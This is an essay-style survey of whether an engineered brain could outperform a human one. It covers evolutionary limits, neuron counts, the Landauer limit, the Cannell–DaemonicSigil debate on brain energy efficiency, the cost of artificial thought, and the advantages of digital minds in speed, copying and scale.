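Whether these limits matter for an artificial brain depends on why they exist. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, offer a useful test, although they wrote about enhancing people rather than building machines. For any proposed improvement, they ask why humans have not already evolved it. If there is no good answer, the improvement probably has a hidden drawback. They accept three kinds of answer: conditions have changed since the trait evolved, people want something that evolution did not select for, or evolution could not produce the improvement.

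Some limits apply to anything made of neurons. Ion channels are noisy whatever the brain's size, axons conduct slowly, and a chemical synapse takes a millisecond or two to pass on a signal. These limits would all apply to an artificial brain grown from living cells but not to one built from other materials, though electronics has physical limits of its own. Evolution could not have switched to such materials, because cells have to build with proteins, in water, at body temperature. Bostrom and Sandberg give high-performance silicon chips as an example of something useful to animals that evolution was unlikely ever to produce.

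Other limits apply only to an animal that has to be born, fed and kept alive. A newborn's brain uses about 60% of the baby's energy, which the mother must supply. The baby's head has to fit through a pelvis that also has to be good for walking. A longer childhood would give the brain more time to grow, but childhood used to be very dangerous. Food is now plentiful in rich countries and caesareans are available, so Bostrom and Sandberg think some of these compromises are already out of date for people. An engineer can ignore nearly all of these limits, because an artificial brain can fill a building and draw as much power as its owners will pay for.

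Some of the brain's limits also reflect what evolution selected for. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more surviving descendants, and skill at neuroscience has rarely done that. Hunter-gatherers seldom needed to count past ten, and writing is only about 5,000 years old. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) suggest that fairly small changes to the brain might therefore greatly improve people's ability at formal mathematics, perhaps at the expense of their sense of smell or direction. A machine that does research doesn't need either sense.

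Evolution can also miss an improvement within its reach. It works by small steps, each of which has to be useful at the time, so it can get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse even though a large one would help. The human appendix may be an example. Having no appendix would prevent appendicitis, but a smaller appendix gets infected more easily, so selection may work against the intermediate steps. Evolution is slow as well. By Bostrom and Sandberg's figures, a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes about 230,000 years to spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population, most of the time *Homo sapiens* has existed.

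For these reasons, the best brain that animals could evolve by small steps does not limit how good a machine could be. But a machine would not automatically benefit from being free of biological limits. Human brains have relatively few long-distance connections, partly because these take up space and use energy. A faithful emulation would have just as few, even though it would not have to fit inside a skull, and adding useful ones would require the same understanding as enlarging the cortex. Bostrom and Sandberg warn that people who change a complex evolved system without understanding why it is the way it is will usually make it worse.

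### Signs of room for improvement

People with larger brains do only slightly better on intelligence tests, which suggests that volume is not the main limit on human intelligence. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave et al., 2019) compared brain scans and reasoning scores for 13,608 British adults, in a preregistered analysis that adjusted for age, sex, height, social background and genetic ancestry. The correlation was 0.19, so brain volume accounted for about 4% of the variation in scores. Brain volume typically varies by about 10% from person to person, so if the link is causal, a brain 10% larger would add about 3 IQ points.

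The true correlation may be higher, because the test was imprecise, with only 13 questions and a two-minute limit. Bostrom and Sandberg cite an earlier figure of 0.33, from a review of many smaller studies. Even that correlation would leave nearly 90% of the variation in ability unexplained by brain size. Some of this remaining variation comes from upbringing and measurement error, but some must come from internal differences between brains of the same size. The calculations about the largest workable brain are therefore less important than they seem, since people differ a great deal in ability without differing much in brain volume.

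Comparisons between species suggest that the number of neurons in the cortex matters more than the size of the brain. In *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human total, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum. The elephant's cerebral cortex had about twice the mass of a human's but only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in humans. Gorillas and orangutans have about half as many cortical neurons as humans. On these figures, humans may have the most cortical neurons of any animal, and building a brain with more would be promising to try.

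*Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* reports that the long-finned pilot whale, a kind of dolphin, has twice as many neurons in its neocortex as a human. If so, either pilot whales are more intelligent than people have recognised, or the number of neurons does not by itself determine intelligence. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* disputes the count. The pilot whale figure, over 37 billion, comes from counting cells in thin slices and scaling up. Another method dissolves the tissue and counts cell nuclei in a sample of the liquid. Results from using that method on related land mammals predict only about 3 billion neurons for the pilot whale. Because the two figures differ more than tenfold, whales can't yet show whether more neurons mean more intelligence.

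The most optimistic argument that the brain has room for improvement comes from genetics, and the physicist Stephen Hsu made it in *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming* (2014). Thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect on intelligence, and everyone has a mixture of helpful and unhelpful ones. Suppose N variants are each equally likely to raise or lower a person's score by one unit. The scores in a population would then have a standard deviation of √N, because most of the effects cancel out. Someone with the helpful version of every variant would score N units above average, which is √N standard deviations. With 10,000 variants, that is 100 standard deviations, or 1,500 IQ points above average. Hsu doubts that IQ scores mean anything that high, but he is confident that such a person would be far more able than anyone who has ever lived.

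The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the effects keep adding up far beyond the range in which geneticists have measured them. Nearly all the people they have studied are within four standard deviations of the average. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo et al., 2022) found about 12,000 variants that influence height. A standard deviation in height is about 7 centimetres, so by Hsu's reasoning the right combination of variants would produce a person more than 8 metres tall, whose heart and bones could not support a body that size.

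Hsu replies that breeders have already pushed animals well outside their natural range. At eight weeks, a 2005 broiler chicken weighed over four times as much as a 1957 breed given the same feed. Modern broilers are also prone to lameness and heart failure, the sort of hidden drawback that Bostrom and Sandberg would predict. Read cautiously, this suggests that human genes could probably produce people somewhat more intelligent than any so far, without a new kind of brain. We don't know how much more intelligent, and the answer would apply to brains that grow from human genes.

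### Ten bits a second

The brain looks surprisingly slow when judged by what people do. In *The unbearable slowness of being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. For example, an expert typist types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

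Other activities give similar results. A Rubik's cube has about 4 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A champion who solves the cube blindfolded can memorise its arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits per second. Most of the tasks that Zheng and Meister collected, from video games to reading, have rates between about 5 and 50 bits per second. The eyes and other senses take in around a billion bits per second. At 10 bits per second, a century of experience would fit in about 4 gigabytes.

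These figures count only the choices that matter for the task, so they exclude the muscle adjustments that keep the typist upright and the fingers on target. They also don't measure how good the choices are. A chess player typically has about 30 legal moves, so any move carries around 5 bits, whether a grandmaster or a beginner makes it. A machine could therefore produce many more bits per second without making better choices.

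People can follow only one line of thought at a time, even though the brain has billions of neurons that work in parallel. Zheng and Meister suggest that human thought may have inherited this limit from the earliest nervous systems, which steered animals toward food and away from danger. An animal can be in only one place, so it needs to make only one decision at a time about where to go next. If they are right, the limit comes from how animals lived, and an artificial brain might not have it.

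This limit may also be harder to remove than this history suggests. A mind that followed a hundred lines of thought at once might have trouble combining them into one plan. Perhaps no animal has solved that problem because there is no easy way to do it, or perhaps no animal ever needed to. Biologists cannot yet tell which, since every brain they can study belongs to an animal with only one body to control.

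## How close is the brain to the physical limits of computing?

Some limits on the brain apply only to living tissue, but others, such as the limit on energy efficiency, come from physics and apply to every computer. If the brain is already close to that limit, an engineered brain could not do much more thinking with the same amount of energy, though it might still be better in other ways.

Estimates of how close the brain comes to this limit differ widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, estimated in 2021 that the brain spends about 500,000 times as much energy on computing as the limit requires. Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI hardware, put the figure at about 10 times for a brain of its size in *Brain Efficiency* (2022). He called Yudkowsky "completely out of his depth" after quoting his estimate in *Contra Yudkowsky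 on AI Doom* (2023).

Cannell thinks the answer affects how fast a takeoff could be. If Yudkowsky is right, engineers could still improve chips about a millionfold after matching the brain's efficiency. That would take perhaps two decades at the usual pace, but an intelligence explosion might make it happen much faster. If the brain is already near the limit, most of the possible improvement will have been made by the time chips match it.

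### The least energy that erasing a bit can use

A bit of memory holds either 0 or 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0, whatever it held before. Two possible states become one, so the memory's entropy (a measure of how many states it could be in) falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy never falls, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020*, Riedel, a physicist, describes temperature as the exchange rate between energy and entropy. Adding this entropy to surroundings at temperature T therefore takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, which leaves the computer as heat. This minimum is called the Landauer limit, after the physicist Rolf Landauer.

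At the human body's temperature of about 310 kelvin, erasing one bit takes at least 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 joules, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain that runs on 20 watts could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

The heat is so slight that nobody measured it until 2012. Johnston (2012) reported in *Wiping data will cost you energy* that physicists used a laser to create two neighbouring wells, trapped a tiny bead in them and tracked it as it flipped from one to the other.

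Lowering the temperature lowers the limit in proportion, but this does not help much on Earth. A refrigerator has to pump the heat out into warmer surroundings, and even a perfect one would use as much energy as the cooling saved.

Avoiding erasure would help more, because the limit applies to erasing information, not to computing itself. A reversible step loses no information, since its inputs can be worked out from its outputs. *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures* traces the study of reversible programs to Charles Bennett's work in 1973. According to Riedel, one of Bennett's methods makes a large computation at most two or three times slower. But conventional computers use thousands of times kT on each operation, so for now, avoiding erasures would save almost no energy.

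The figure of 7 × 10²¹ is an upper limit, and Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain is anywhere near it. Most of what happens in a brain, such as maintaining its cells, produces entropy without computing anything. Signaling in living things can also be very wasteful, and Riedel mentions cases that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

### Cannell's estimates for wires and synapses

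Cannell argues that useful computation requires far more energy than the Landauer limit, and that the brain uses close to this larger amount. He does not claim that the brain performs 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

Noise is one reason computing takes more energy than the Landauer limit. Random molecular motion can push a bit from one state to the other, with a probability of about e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy that separates the states. At 0.02 electronvolts, the probability is close to 50%. At 0.1 it is 1 or 2%, and at 1 it is less than one in 10¹⁶. Cannell therefore allows 0.1 electronvolts for an unreliable bit and 1 for a reliable one, which are 5 and 50 times the Landauer limit.

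Cannell models each fibre in the brain's wiring as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long. Each tile copies the bit to the next, and every copy requires a minimum amount of energy. The brain has roughly a million kilometres of axons and dendrites (dendrites carry signals into a neuron), and Cannell assumes that each fibre carries about 10 bits a second. On these assumptions, the wiring needs at least about 1 watt, or about 0.1 watts if the signals are less reliable.

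Cannell assumes that each synapse does something like multiplication, scaling an incoming signal by the strength of the connection. It does this in analog form, with the number of charged particles representing the size of the signal. A count of N particles varies randomly by around √N, so distinguishing 256 levels, or 8 bits, takes about 256², or 65,000, particles. At 0.1 electronvolts each, one multiplication uses roughly 6,000 electronvolts. By his estimate, the brain's synapses perform the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications a second, which would take 0.1 to 1 watt.

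Wires and synapses together might then need up to 2 watts, and Cannell assumes the whole brain runs on 10. This comparison is the basis for his claim that the brain is within about an order of magnitude of the limit.

Cannell also points out that the predicted number of particles is close to the number of ions that cross the membrane when a typical synapse receives a signal. Yudkowsky had cited the thousands of ions that neurons pump in and out as evidence of waste. If Cannell is right, a synapse needs that many to be precise.

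The result depends heavily on how precise synapses are. Each bit less of precision cuts the number of particles needed by a factor of four. Cannell cites measurements averaging around 5 bits in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. A 5-bit multiplication needs only about 1,000 particles, or 100 electronvolts, a sixtieth of his 8-bit figure. He accepts that most synapses fall well short of 8 bits, but argues that the most precise ones account for most of the total, and that artificial neural networks seem to need 5 to 8 bits per connection to learn well.

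The qualification "for its size" matters too, because a smaller brain would have shorter wires and use less energy to send signals along them. Cannell estimates that the brain is probably ten times wider than it needs to be, and puts it within "a few" orders of magnitude of the limits that would apply at any size. He thinks heat prevents it from shrinking, and calculates that a brain a tenth as wide with the same power would reach about 900°C if it could lose heat only by radiation. But as one commenter on the dispute objected, brains and chips lose their heat to something cooler that touches them, such as blood or a metal heat sink. Cannell answered that coolant can carry off only so much heat through a smaller surface, which is a real engineering difficulty but not a limit on computing itself.

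### What one multiplication has to cost

DaemonicSigil, a pseudonymous writer with a good knowledge of physics, replied to Cannell in April 2023. In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, he or she argued that thermodynamics requires none of the extra energy use.

Protecting a bit from noise requires a large energy difference between its two states, but a machine can recover most of this energy when it erases the bit. In a follow-up, *Time and energy costs to erase a bit*, DaemonicSigil modelled a procedure that does so. The machine lowers the barrier between the states and then slowly raises the energy of one of them, so that the particle representing the bit has time to move to the other. By the time the unwanted state's energy is high enough to keep the bit secure, the particle is almost never in that state, so the machine rarely has to spend energy lifting it.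 The average energy used stays close to the Landauer limit, even though the erasure hardly ever fails.

Cannell objected that raising and lowering barriers must itself take energy. Mike Frank, a specialist in reversible computing whom both writers had cited, joined the discussion and explained that his figure of around 1 electronvolt was for conventional designs, which discard the energy of the signal. A more complicated procedure could in theory use less energy, but it would generally take longer, and most analyses leave out the energy needed to run the controls. So DaemonicSigil seems to be right about the physics, but Cannell has good reason to doubt that anyone will build such a machine soon. Slow erasure might suit hardware that ran at the speed of neurons, but it would be less useful in a machine designed to think much faster than people.

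The largest disagreement is over arithmetic. DaemonicSigil pointed out that engineers can use digital multiplication instead of analog. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 16 bits of input. Even if the machine erases all of them afterwards, the Landauer limit of 0.02 electronvolts per bit sets a minimum of only 0.32 electronvolts, almost 20,000 times less than the 6,000 that DaemonicSigil attributes to Cannell's method. This would hold even if the brain's noise turned out to be useful, because a computer can absorb random bits from its surroundings and, in principle, gain energy by doing so.

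DaemonicSigil's lower figure assumes the machine erases nothing between the inputs and the answer, which requires reversible logic. An ordinary 8-bit multiplier contains several hundred logic gates, most of which lose information. At 1 electronvolt per gate, it would use a few hundred electronvolts, before counting the wires or the several transistors in each gate. Cannell thinks that once these are included, digital multiplication has no clear advantage at 8 bits or below. DaemonicSigil's figure is the least energy that physics permits, while Cannell's is closer to what an engineer using familiar methods might achieve.

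### How much computing the brain does

With an independent estimate of the brain's computing power, we can see how much of the dispute depends on these two numbers. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of making such an estimate. All four use FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs each second on numbers stored in a standard format.

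One method estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to do what the brain does, which gave 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Another takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already do fairly well, such as the retina, and scales up the computation they use to the whole brain. A third uses the Landauer limit to set an upper bound. Riedel thinks replicating the brain's work is very unlikely to take more than one FLOP for each bit the brain erases, so the brain's energy budget implies a maximum of around 10²² FLOP/s. The last method, which Carlsmith discusses only briefly, is based on how much information moves around the brain.

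Carlsmith concluded that, given the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is less than 10%. These are estimates of how much computing power would be enough, not of how many operations the brain performs, and Carlsmith warns readers to treat them as tentative.

Suppose, though, that the brain's work amounts to 10¹⁵ multiplications of 8-bit numbers a second:

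| Energy per multiplication | Power needed | A 20-watt brain uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 electronvolts (DaemonicSigil) | 0.00005 watts | 400,000 times as much |
| 6,000 electronvolts (Cannell) | 1 watt | 20 times as much |

The upper row gives a figure close to Yudkowsky's half a million. Adding another watt for wiring to the lower row brings the brain within a factor of ten of the limit, as Cannell says. So Yudkowsky and Cannell could agree on how much the brain computes and still disagree almost completely about its efficiency.

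The answer also depends on how much the brain computes, which Carlsmith's estimate leaves uncertain. If the brain does 10¹³ multiplications a second, it uses 2,000 times more energy than necessary, even by Cannell's estimate of the energy each multiplication needs. By the same estimate, 10¹⁷ multiplications a second would take nearly 100 watts, more than the brain has. Cannell takes this as evidence that the high estimates of the brain's computation are wrong, but his argument depends on his energy estimate being right.

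### Moving bits

Cannell says that sending signals usually takes more energy than processing them. DaemonicSigil replied that thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and the energy used to set it moving can be recovered when it stops.

Cannell accepts that light and superconducting wires could carry signals without this loss. But the wavelength of light is about a thousand times too large for the short connections that make up most of a chip, and he considers superconductors even less practical. DaemonicSigil notes that some superconductors work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, so a computer using them would need cooling but no new discovery in physics.

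In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that ordinary metal wires could also lose much less energy. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire could carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Chips run wires at the same voltage as the transistors at their ends because it is simpler. The energy lost in a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so a voltage 700 times higher than necessary increases the loss about half a million times.

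Engineers could in principle fix this by fitting each transistor with a microscopic device that raises the voltage, or by inventing a switch that works at a lower voltage. Researchers have demonstrated some of the pieces in the lab. Byrnes does not expect to see them in commercial chips soon, because manufacturers would have to make billions of them cheaply on every chip.

He also rejected the model of a wire as a row of tiles, each copying a bit to the next. On a short metal wire, the voltage rises almost everywhere at once, so no energy is spent on repeated copying. The model suits an axon better, since an axon regenerates its spike repeatedly along its length. But in that case the energy spent on copying is a drawback of axons, and an engineer could avoid it by using something else.

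Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had given a talk on Cannell's views, offered a prize in April 2023 for checking them. His announcement, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, described DaemonicSigil's reply as unconvincing because it relied on exotic reversible computers that Cannell had never meant to cover. The contest drew more than a hundred comments. In one, spxtr tested Cannell's limit for wires against the published specifications of a thick coaxial cable 100 metres long. With 1 watt of signal going in, the cable loses 0.906 watts as heat and could carry up to 160 billion bits a second. That is about 0.05 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule) per bit per millimetre, some 200 times below the 10 that Cannell had given as a lower bound.

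Cannell correctly replied that such a cable is far too thick to use inside a chip, and spxtr agreed that real chips use 10 to 100 femtojoules. But spxtr attributed this to engineering constraints, not a theoretical minimum.

In July, *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* named DaemonicSigil, Byrnes, spxtr and Ege Erdil as winners. Gietelink Oldenziel had become much more sceptical of Cannell and thought the tile model was probably invalid, though he still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. He described himself as a layman and gave the prizes for new technical arguments, so the result is not an expert verdict. But coaxial cable is a counterexample to a general limit on wires.

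### What Cannell conceded

In the comments on DaemonicSigil's post, Cannell said that his limit applied only to "conventional non-exotic irreversible computers", the kind that people know how to build. He agreed that he should be more careful to say so, and wrote that reversible or quantum computers could obviously become more efficient eventually.

Both sides now agree that physics permits a computer far more efficient than the brain, which settles the question of principle for the second premise. Cannell's claim can still stand as a forecast about engineering. He points out that chip makers are approaching the limits of miniaturisation while brains are still more efficient than chips, and argues that progress should not be slowing down yet if a millionfold improvement were possible. But progress in one technology can stall long before physics requires it to. For example, transistors that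 need 500 millivolts would reach a limit of their own even if a better switch were possible.

The concession matters less for the scenario Cannell most wanted to refute. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) describes it as an AI system going from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilisation within days or so. Nobody could design, manufacture and install a new kind of computer in that time, so the first such system would have to run on the chips it already had.

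The Landauer limit would not stop an artificial brain from improving its software. It sets the minimum energy needed to erase each bit, but not the number of erasures a thought requires. Someone who takes a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers uses about 1,200 joules of brain energy, while an ordinary processor can do it with less than a millionth of a joule. The processor is further from the Landauer limit on each operation, but it needs far fewer operations. Cannell mentions multiplying large numbers as an exception, a task brains did not evolve to do. Research mathematics and chip design are also too recent for brains to have evolved to do them, and nobody knows how many operations they require.

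Cannell argues that the brain's software is also efficient. People can recognise what is in a picture in 100 milliseconds to a second. Each step of processing in the cortex takes around 10 milliseconds, so the brain does this in a dozen to a hundred steps, which he thinks is close to the minimum. He then extends the conclusion from vision to the rest of thought, because he thinks the cortex learns everything in roughly the same way. This is a much bigger leap than any in his physical arguments. Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to refine vision, far longer than it has had to refine human reasoning, and a small number of steps does not rule out waste within each step. Cannell himself calls the software argument "softer and less quantitative".

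### The gap between brains and today's chips

In practice, brains are still far more energy-efficient than AI hardware. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, wrote that brains are orders of magnitude more efficient at learning and adapting over a lifetime, and looked for biological principles that engineers could use.

The size of the gap depends on how much computation the brain is estimated to do. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second on 700 watts. If Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is right, one such chip does as much arithmetic as a brain for 35 times the power. Across the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, matching the brain at the H100's efficiency would take between 7 watts, less than the brain uses, and 70 kilowatts.

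Memory is a harder problem for chips than arithmetic. By Cannell's estimate, the brain's synapses store about 10¹⁵ bits, which would fill the memory of more than 1,500 of these chips. An ordinary chip also has to fetch the strength of each connection from memory before using it. Cannell calculated that fetching every connection strength in a brain-sized network 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts on 2021 hardware. The brain avoids nearly all of this energy use by storing the strength of each connection in the synapse that uses it, which is also the idea behind neuromorphic hardware.

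Ordinary chips use less power per copy when they run many copies of the same network at once, because a chip can fetch a connection once and use it for many copies. Cannell estimated that about 1,000 graphics chips could run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network at 1 kilowatt or less per copy, about 100 times the power he assumes for a brain. This approach requires enough work for 1,000 copies of the same mind.

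Part of the gap in learning comes from the amount of training data rather than the chips. By age 30, a person's brain has used about 5,300 kilowatt-hours, roughly half the electricity an average American home uses in a year, and has had only one person's experience to learn from. Cannell suggested that GPT-4, OpenAI's language model from 2023, may have trained on the equivalent of 1,000 human lifetimes. A system that could learn from less data would use less energy on any hardware.

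### What a year of thought would cost

Suppose Cannell is entirely right, and no artificial brain will ever use less energy per thought than a human one. At 10 watts, a brain uses about 88 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $13 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The least energy that a conventional computer needs rises in proportion to its speed. Cannell calculates that an artificial brain as efficient as a human one would use 10 watts at the top speed of neurons, about 1,000 steps a second, and 10 kilowatts at a million steps a second. The faster version would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. It would draw 1,000 times the power for a thousandth of the time, so the energy bill would be the same:

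| Artificial brain | Power | Time for a year's thinking | Energy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As efficient as a human brain, at human speed | 10 W | 1 year | 88 kWh | $13 |
| As efficient as a human brain, 1,000 times faster | 10 kW | 8.8 hours | 88 kWh | $13 |
| 100 times less efficient, at human speed | 1 kW | 1 year | 8,800 kWh | $1,300 |
| 1,000 times less efficient, at human speed | 10 kW | 1 year | 88,000 kWh | $13,000 |

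Even in the last row, the electricity costs less than a researcher's salary in a rich country. If engineers could improve on the brain by Yudkowsky's factor of half a million, a year of thought would cost a few thousandths of a cent. The dispute over efficiency is therefore about the price of thought, which is already low enough at the brain's efficiency for artificial researchers to be worth running.

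A limit on efficiency does not cap speed. Cannell does say that a superintelligence on conventional hardware could not think much faster than an artificial brain on equivalent hardware at the same clock rate. But that compares one machine with another, and either could be much faster than a person. In the discussion with his critics, he wrote that the largest effect of digital minds would probably be "just raw speed". (Heat would make very high speeds difficult. At a billion steps a second, a brain-sized machine would draw 10 megawatts, far more than anyone could remove from something the size of a head, so its builders would have to spread it out.)

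A limit on energy efficiency doesn't cap the total amount of thinking either. One commenter compared birds with jets. A bird may fly further per calorie, but the jet is faster and carries passengers, because people can give it as much fuel as they are willing to buy. A large power station produces about a gigawatt, enough for 100 million artificial brains at 10 watts each, or for 100,000 that run 1,000 times faster.

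At 1 kilowatt each, the same station could power only a million agents, and a billion would use roughly a quarter of the world's electricity. Cannell still imagined billions of such agents, and up to a trillion if neuromorphic hardware cut each agent's power use to 10 watts. Each would also need chips. When a critic suggested making more, Cannell replied that Nvidia did not yet produce a million high-end chips a year, and that even a tenfold increase would take time.

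## How an engineered brain could be better than a natural one

Cheap artificial researchers would be useful even if they were no better than human ones, but several writers expect them to be much better. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) surveys ways a digital mind might outdo people, from better hardware to freedom from human biases. The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten advantages in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI Impacts reproduces the list. Steven Byrnes's *Response to Blake Richards* lists copying, teamwork, speed and quality of thought, and his *Foom & Doom 1* adds better motivation and the ability to merge what copies have learned.

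Bostrom also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for a reading group on his book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, and does best at jobs that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot. Bostrom thinks any of the three could eventually create the other two.

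### Running faster

Engineers could speed up an emulation without understanding how it works, by running the same program on faster hardware. The faster machine would draw more power, but each thought need not use more energy. Sotala points out that a mind only 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month of thinking time every year.

Byrnes expects a speedup of about 100 times. Chips switch about 10 million times faster than neurons, so engineers could be 100,000 times worse than the brain at dividing up the work and still reach that speedup. The 100,000 figure is more of a safety margin than an estimate, since a processor cycle is not equivalent to a neuron's spike. The detailed simulation of a mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer ran 32 times slower than a real brain.

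Computers now gain power mainly by doing more things at once, which does not always make a single mind faster. Under Amdahl's law, from 1967, if a fraction f of the work can be split among n processors, the speedup is 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n). If 95% of the work can be split, no number of processors will make it more than 20 times faster. Most of a brain's work should split well, since neurons already operate in parallel, but the processors still have to exchange signals at every step.

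The same arithmetic applies to a project that has to wait for the outside world. Suppose a project takes a human team five years, and a fifth of that time goes on waiting for cells to grow or parts to arrive. A team that thinks 1,000 times faster does its four years of thinking in a day and a half, but still waits a year. It finishes about five times sooner, and thinking a million times faster would hardly help:

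| Share of the project spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times sooner | 1,000 times sooner | 1,000,000 times sooner |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The table assumes that the faster team still needs the same experiments. But its year of waiting gives it 1,000 years of thinking time, which it could use to analyse old results and plan better tests. If that made half the waiting unnecessary, the project would finish almost ten times sooner. How much thought can replace experiment depends on the field. A mathematician hardly has to wait for the outside world, while someone testing a drug has to wait for patients to respond.

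Dealing with people would also feel slow. To a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, a one-second reply would seem to last about 17 minutes. Bostrom suggests that such a mind might cope by living in a virtual world or having a very small body.

### Learning by acting in the world

Jeff Hawkins, a neuroscientist who studies the cortex, thinks speed is less useful than it seems because of how minds learn. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Jeff Hawkins*, he describes intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world, and says that brains learn mainly by moving and seeing what changes. For example, people learn the layout of a house by walking from room to room. If a bottle cap turns the wrong way, they notice that their model of the bottle is wrong. A mind without new experience could think very fast and never find out that its model was wrong. According to *A Thousand Brains*,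 a reader's notes on Hawkins's book of that name, even a machine a million times faster than a brain would face physical constraints, because building hardware, collecting data and making discoveries all take time.

Simulation is one answer, since a virtual house can be explored as fast as the computer can run it, and Hawkins himself accepts that an intelligent machine's body could be virtual. But a simulation contains only what its programmers put in and whatever follows from that. A machine can use one to learn to walk or to design a circuit, but not to find a side effect that depends on biology nobody has discovered.

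Machines can also gain experience in parallel, so a thousand robots can collect a thousand hours of it in one hour. Byrnes expects that a brain-like AGI could go from a blank start to adult ability in a couple of weeks. By age 20, a person has been awake for about 117,000 hours. To fit that into two weeks, about 350 copies would have to learn around the clock at human speed, or fewer if they learned faster in simulation. This works only if the copies can pool what they learn and if not too much of it has to be learned in order, as counting must be learned before algebra.

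Copies of a trained machine also start out knowing whatever it has learned. Simulation, parallel experience and copying resolve most of Hawkins's objection where the knowledge already exists. They help much less with discoveries that depend on how fast natural processes run. Testing a drug on more patients gives a more reliable result, but researchers still have to wait five years to learn its five-year effects.

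### More neurons and more memory

Bostrom says people can keep only four or five items in working memory. Byrnes thinks the number of neurons in the cortex limits how complicated an idea a person can hold in mind. People have to break more complicated ideas into pieces and consider them one at a time, so they may miss connections between the pieces. Byrnes expects engineers to build a machine that runs an algorithm like the cortex's at 100 times the scale.

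The designers of a brain-like AGI could choose a larger network before training it, though Byrnes accepts that they would have to adjust its design. To enlarge an emulation, engineers would have to know how to wire new neurons into a brain that had already grown. If each neuron kept the same number of connections, a brain 100 times larger would need roughly 100 times the hardware, and it would use 2 kilowatts even if it were as efficient as a human brain.

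Signal delays would limit the size of an engineered brain less than they limit the size of a biological one. Bostrom calculates how large a brain could be if a signal had to cross it and return within 10 milliseconds. With the fastest nerve fibres, the limit is about 0.11 cubic metres, some 80 times the volume of a human brain. With signals that travel at the speed of light, the machine could be the size of a dwarf planet.

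How much the extra neurons would help is much less clear. Byrnes notes that larger versions of machine learning systems have repeatedly surprised their developers with new abilities, and Sotala cites studies that link brain size to intelligence in rats, in people and across species. But the link among people is weak, and nobody has tested anything like a hundredfold increase. Hawkins thinks the cortex consists of about 150,000 columns that each learn their own models of things and then vote on what they perceive. If he is right, adding columns might produce richer models or just more votes for the same answer.

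Digital storage is cheap, and Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult's long-term memory contains only about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. However, a brain emulation would store its memories as changes to its simulated synapses. A disk connected to it would be like a very fast library, where the emulation would still have to look things up.

### Copying a trained mind

Copying a mind requires only a computer to run the copy on, not an understanding of how the mind works. By contrast, raising an American child to 18 costs $216,000 to $252,000, according to figures Sotala cites, and skilled work often requires years of further training.

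The number of copies that could run at once depends on how much computation each one needs. Sotala considers a network the size of the largest botnets (groups of computers hijacked by criminals), but with each computer 100 times more powerful than those of 2012. It could run 12,000 copies of a mind that needed 10¹³ FLOP/s, or 120 copies if each needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. According to the range Sotala gives, an emulation might need at least 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is more than the whole network could provide.

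Copies of one researcher would share the same blind spots, but Byrnes expects that a machine bad at writing advertisements, for example, could train another to do it well. A group of machines could then divide up its work much as human society does.

Adding more minds helps with some tasks much more than others. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact online. Someone who thinks and acts ten times faster will find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once may find it only slightly sooner than one.

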